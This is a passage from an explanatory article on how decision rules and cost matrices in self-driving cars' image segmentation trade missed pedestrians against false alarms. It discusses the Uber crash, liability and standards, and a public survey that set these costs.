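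Uber had therefore decided how much weight to give false alarms in the part of the system that controls braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable, since developers expect errors in a test system. But it found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash had become unavoidable increased the risk. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed in such cases, and to keep an object's history when its class changed.

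The crash is weaker evidence about cost matrices, because a higher cost for missing a person might have produced the right label but might also have added another change of class. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she was watching her phone, and thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Some newer driving systems, including those of Tesla and the British company Wayve, use networks trained to go from camera images to driving actions. Such a network need not produce a segmentation map for the car to act on, so there may be no cost matrix to inspect. When it is unclear whether a person is ahead, the car's behavior depends on the human driving the network was trained on and on the penalties that engineers set in training for collisions, hard braking and delay. The trade-off remains, but it is harder to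 find, and nobody can change it by swapping one rule for another after training. Gottschalk and colleagues' argument still applies to these systems, but their method of exposing the trade-off mostly doesn't.

### Objections from the trolley problem

Other objections come from the debate about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Critics say that self-driving cars will hardly ever face such a dilemma. Chan and colleagues replied that this objection doesn't apply to decision rules, because a segmentation system uses a decision rule for every pixel of every image.

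Gottschalk and colleagues did recognize a related objection, that all reasonable cost matrices might lead to practically the same results. Experiments can test this. Using the costs from the group's own survey changed how many people near the car the network overlooked, although the maps looked almost identical. This answers the objection for that network, but the result might be different for a better network.

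Critics also say that real decisions differ morally from trolley cases, because manufacturers have duties towards their customers and real outcomes are uncertain. Chan and colleagues accepted that this objection affects them too, since people can't judge a cost matrix well in the abstract. They proposed showing people the consequences of each matrix along with the numbers. Their problem is closer to real driving than the trolley problem in one respect, because it starts from uncertainty about what is on the road.

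### A "way out" through Maximum Likelihood?

In an overview for a 2020 conference, Rottmann and colleagues called the Maximum Likelihood rule "natural" and, just after noting that setting explicit costs raises ethical problems, said it offers "a way out". The group included every author of the workshop paper except Dardashti. Their remark is awkward because the workshop paper warns against choosing a rule for being mathematically "natural".

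By the workshop paper's standards, adopting the rule does not avoid the ethical problem. The engineer no longer has to specify the costs, but the car still acts on those built into the rule, which appear in the overview right after the remark.

The overview can be read more generously, since it again suggests using the Maximum Likelihood map as a warning, which commits the car to less than a label does. But somebody must still decide how the car should respond to a warning, and therefore how many false alarms to tolerate.

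### Who answers for the numbers

In the workshop paper, Gottschalk and colleagues offer no theory of blame or legal liability. They ask for transparency, which they call a precondition for handling these issues responsibly and debating them openly. This modest demand would require a manufacturer to state which rule it uses, what costs that rule implies, and how many people the rule detects and how many false alarms it produces in tests.

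Under rules 10 and 11 of the German Ethics Commission, accountability shifts from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the relevant decisions, and the usual principles of product liability apply. Manufacturers must keep improving their systems, including those already on the road. The Commission compared this with airbags. If one inflates wrongly and kills somebody, that death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. By that standard, a company that had never examined its decision rule would be in a weak position, because alternatives are easy to test. Under rule 12, an independent body should review the guidance for programming automated vehicles.

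German law has since adopted parts of this. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. Like the Commission's rules, this provision covers conflicts among people and things that the car has already recognised. It doesn't specify how probable it must be that something is a person before the car treats it as one.

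Technical standards also leave this open. In 2022 Chan and colleagues mentioned two that were still in preparation. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in 2024 and ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems, in 2025. Both cover how a manufacturer derives safety requirements and shows that a system meets them, but neither prescribes confusion costs. Safety engineers also aim to avoid "unreasonable" risk, but the 2022 article quotes a standard that defines this as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", so applying the term still requires a moral judgment.

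Chan and colleagues listed software engineers, companies, philosophers trained in ethics, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public as possible decision-makers, but didn't choose between them. Engineers understand the formula best but may not realise that it raises a moral question. Companies have a commercial interest in cars that rarely brake unnecessarily, and judges usually see a case only after somebody has been hurt.

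The article also discusses the philosopher Jason Millar's proposal to involve the passenger, much as doctors need a patient's informed consent. Consent works better for risks to the passenger than for a cost matrix, which also affects pedestrians who never agreed to it. The group tried out only one of these candidates, the public.

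## Asking the public to set the costs, and how others took up the work

Chan and colleagues ran an online survey between June 2019 and November 2020 in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers, about ten each. The new co-authors of the resulting article included Meike Osinski and Nikol Rummel, educational researchers from Ruhr University Bochum. The article also covers how well people coped with the task.

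### What respondents had to do

Each question showed a street scene from Cityscapes with one object, such as a pedestrian, highlighted. The respondent rated how bad it would be for the car to mistake this object for something in each of the five other groups. The groups were nearly the same as in the 2019 experiment, but bicycles and motorcycles now counted as "dynamic", like cars, instead of "static".

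Respondents set five sliders, each with seven steps from 1 to 1,000,000. A 1 meant the mistake was no worse than confusing a car with a bus, 10 meant "nearly harmless" and 1,000,000 meant "fatal". At the start, the website randomly assigned each person to judge the scenes either as a passenger in the self-driving car or as someone outside it.

Each answer supplied costs for one column of the matrix, because the true class was fixed and only the predicted class varied. The cost of mistaking a pedestrian for a car therefore came from pictures of pedestrians, and the cost of the reverse mistake came from pictures of cars. Respondents never saw the two mistakes side by side, although the ratio of their costs decides the label.

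### How the ratings differed

On average, outsiders rated mistaking a human for road as about 324,000 times as serious as confusing a car with a bus, while passengers rated it as about 55,000 times as serious. The gap between women and men was wider, at about 447,000 times for women and 40,000 for men.

To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, Chan and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variance between two groups to the variance within them. They shuffled the group labels a million times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a larger ratio than the real data. This happened in 0.52% of the shuffles for passengers and outsiders, and in none for women and men.

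These figures probably overstate the certainty because, as the article describes the test, the authors shuffled labels across answers rather than people. Somebody who pushes every slider to the top will tend to do so in all ten of their answers, which belong to the same group. Shuffling by answer scatters them over both groups, which makes the shuffled groups more alike than two random groups of real people would be. The gender difference is so large that it may well remain significant in a test that shuffles people, but the result for the assigned view is less secure.

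The website assigned the views at random, so if that difference is real, the view caused it. The gender difference is harder to interpret, because women and men in the sample may also have differed in what they studied or how they travelled.

Whether respondents were grouped by view or by gender, the two groups were much closer to each other than to the equal costs of the Bayes rule. Chan and colleagues added up the differences between matrices entry by entry and got 4.02 between the two views, about 3.7 between the two genders, and 14.40 between all respondents and equal costs. They didn't test this last difference for significance, but hardly anyone would expect the public to find all mistakes equally bad. They concluded that disagreement between groups is no reason to give up on asking people.

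### What the costs did to the network

The group then applied the average costs to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using the WideResNet38 network. A person again counts as overlooked unless the network found more than half of their pixels. The two distances in the table are the assumed braking distances at 50 and 30 km/h.

| Costs | Human recall | Human precision | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
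|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Bayes rule) | 91.8% | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |
| Passengers | 94.6% | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| Outsiders | 93.7% | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Women | 94.0% | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |
| Men | 94.2% | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| All respondents | 94.3% | 85.5% | not given | not given |

The network found more people with every group's costs than with the Bayes rule. With the passengers' costs, it overlooked 211 fewer people within 46.5 metres, a drop of 28%. Close to the car the gain was smaller, at 13 people out of 90.

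For every 1,000 pixels that truly show a human, the pooled costs avoided about 25 misses and added about 37 false pixels, or only 1.5 for each miss avoided. The altruistic matrix of 2019 added about 27 for each miss avoided in the street region, though with a different network. The public's costs were much milder. Passengers rated missing a human on the road about 10 times as bad as the opposite mistake, and outsiders about 30 times, whereas the altruistic matrix used 1,000. But the milder costs left about 70% of the missed pixels undetected.

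The Bayes rule again scored better overall. Mean intersection over union fell from 90.0% with the Bayes rule to 81.6% with the pooled costs, although for humans alone it fell only from 84.1% to 82.7%. Some of the overall fall probably comes from the sky, which both the survey and the 2019 experiment left out.

The article gives the total number of people within 46.5 metres as 2,394, but its percentages of overlooked people for all five sets of costs fit only a total between 3,943 and 3,952. The June 2022 preprint by Chan and colleagues has the same mismatch. The Bayes rule overlooked 745 people in this zone, which is 18.9% of the total if the percentages are right and 31% if the printed total is right. The mismatch does not affect the comparison between groups, which depends only on the counts.

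### Why higher ratings led to more missed people

Compared with passengers and men, outsiders and women rated missing a human as worse, yet their costs made the network overlook more people. Chan and colleagues called this "somewhat surprising" and explained that only the ratios between costs matter. Outsiders and women also gave higher ratings to the opposite mistakes, such as taking a vehicle for a human. Raising all the sliders expresses general caution but cancels out in the decision rule.

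Passengers gave an average cost of about 1,500 both to taking a human for a vehicle and to taking a vehicle for a human. If a pixel could be either, their threshold for the label "human" is therefore 1,500 / (1,500 + 1,500), or 50%, the same as under the Bayes rule. Outsiders put the cost of taking a human for a vehicle at about 1,400 and the cost of taking a vehicle for a human at about 3,200. Their threshold is 3,200 / (3,200 + 1,400), or about 70%, so a pixel that is 60% likely to be a human gets the label "vehicle".

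The survey asked members of the public how bad it would be to overlook the highlighted object, so someone looking at a picture of a car was thinking about the danger of overlooking a car. The decision rule uses their answer to weigh a false alarm for a pedestrian, which they probably didn't mean.

But the cancellation doesn't happen everywhere. The next table shows the same calculation with each group's average costs, for a pixel that could be either a human or one other thing.

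| Human or ... | Passengers | Outsiders | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 9% | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| sidewalk or terrain | 28% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| static object | 26% | 28% | 27% | 30% |
| traffic light or sign | 44% | 33% | 46% | 33% |
| vehicle, including bicycles | 50% | 70% | 54% | 62% |

Under the costs set by outsiders and women, the decision rule labels a pixel as human much more readily when the alternative is road or sidewalk. It does so less readily only when the alternative is a vehicle or, by a small margin, a static object. The additional missed people therefore probably come from those two cases, which must both be common, since cyclists sit on bicycles and pedestrians often walk past parked cars and walls.

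This makes the surprising result less worrying, since a car would avoid a vehicle or a wall anyway. The outsiders' costs may be better at preventing the most dangerous error, labelling a person as empty road, even though they lead to more missed people overall. We can't tell from the published counts, because they don't show which wrong labels people received.

The gap between groups is also small. The number of people overlooked using passengers' costs differs from the number using outsiders' costs by 73 within 46.5 metres and by five within 20.6 metres. These figures all come from one network and one set of images.

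### Who answered, and did they understand the question?

The respondents were not a cross-section of the public. Of those who gave their age, 55% were between 19 and 24, and the free-text comments were in German. They had also chosen to take part, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was regionally limited. A referee pointed out that an organised group could deliberately distort such a survey.

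Outsiders had a harder task than passengers because everyone saw the same pictures, taken from the car, and the outsiders had only a written instruction to imagine themselves on the street. This may have weakened the effect of the assigned view, so pictures taken from the pavement might have produced a larger difference between the groups.

Many people struggled with the survey. The 412 who rated its difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 on a scale where 3 meant "challenging" and 5 "extremely complicated". Some disliked the sliders, and one wrote that "school grades or grading from 1 to 10 would be easier". The authors had kept the huge range partly because they didn't want to hide the real numbers from the people choosing them.

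Other respondents wrote that they only got a sense of how to rate things as they went along. Early answers may therefore be less reliable than later ones, and with about ten answers per person, they make up a good part of the data. The article warns that people who feel overwhelmed tend to fall back on rules of thumb. Rating everything as very dangerous would be one such rule, and its effect cancels out in the ratios.

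Chan and colleagues wrote that they "do not recommend or disrecommend" using the matrices. This was the right decision, because people misread the effect of their own answers. For future surveys they suggested simpler controls, pictures that match the assigned view, and moving scenes in a driving simulator, where people would have to react as the situation develops. A question that put both mistakes side by side would also help, since people would then give the ratio directly.

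### The comment from industry

The article includes a section from the car industry's point of view. Hüger and Schlicht still worked for the Volkswagen group, Schlicht by then at its software company CARIAD, so this is not an outside review. The section suggests that the survey could be used in designing automated driving systems and could raise public acceptance and trust.

The section also explains why the results are not ready for use. Safety depends on the whole system, and the software that plans the car's path can compensate for some errors in perception. A manufacturer would therefore have to test a cost matrix in the complete car before deriving any safety requirement from it. The section proposes clearer survey questions and a comparison of the network with what human drivers actually see, instead of with what people expect a robot to see.

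This is sound advice, but the section understates the increase in false alarms. According to the section, a system using the public's costs finds more pedestrians "while keeping the false positive rate at almost the same level". But with the passengers' costs, the number of pixels falsely labelled as human rose by more than a third, from about 1.76 million to 2.38 million. Whether a car would brake more often as a result depends on where those pixels are, which is another reason to test the whole system.

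### Reception and parallel work

Few researchers have taken up the survey. In mid-2026, three and a half years after the article appeared, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications and their citations, listed four citations of it. Crossref misses some citations, and a citation may be only a passing mention, but four is still a small number. The group's own survey seems to be the most substantial use of the 2019 workshop paper.

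Liu, Kamale and colleagues also used a cost matrix in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023), but for traffic signs. They cite neither the workshop paper nor the survey. They set the costs in euros, based on estimates of the fines and damage that result from traffic violations. Confusing two signs that require the same driving action costs little or nothing.

Their rule is more cautious than one that minimises expected cost. For each label, it averages the cost of the worst 10% of possible outcomes, then picks the label with the lowest average. Suppose a label has a 5% chance of causing €100,000 of damage and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is €5,000, but its average cost in the worst 10% of cases is €50,000, because half of those cases cause the damage. The car acts on a label only once the accumulated risk falls below a set limit, so it can wait for a clearer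 view.

In simulations with ten kinds of German traffic sign, this rule improved the share of correct driving actions by nearly 20% compared with choosing the most probable sign. When the image was poor, it often chose the construction sign, which makes the car slow down and drive carefully. Liu and colleagues tied the cost of a mistake to what the car would do next, but somebody still has to choose the costs, the 10% and the limit.

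Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, changed how researchers evaluate a segmentation map without changing the labels. Their version of intersection over union gives more weight to pixels that matter for safety, so that thousands of harmless pixels do not outweigh a small but dangerous error. They used it to find unusual and risky scenes in large datasets. The public's costs might have scored better on a measure like this than on the ordinary one, though its weights also require a judgment about which errors matter most. The paper's last author, Tim Fingscheidt, had edited a book on automated driving with Gottschalk.

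*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses the vocabulary closest to that of Gottschalk and colleagues. It compares "egoistic", "altruistic" and "collective" driving, but in the software that plans the car's path rather than in segmentation. The egoistic planner minimises the collision risk estimated from the car's own position, the altruistic planner minimises the risk estimated from other road users' positions, and the collective planner minimises the average of the two. Risk here means the expected severity of a collision. It can differ between the two sides because a cyclist would be hurt more than a driver, or because one of them can't see the other well.

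Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk because it put its own car in so much danger. The other vehicles in the simulations followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the figures may not hold in real traffic.

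Tolksdorf and colleagues left the trade-off to the planner, much as Jeffrey's argument would suggest. But their planner still relies on perception to detect other road users. It also gives equal weight to the car's risk and everyone else's, a choice the researchers made themselves.
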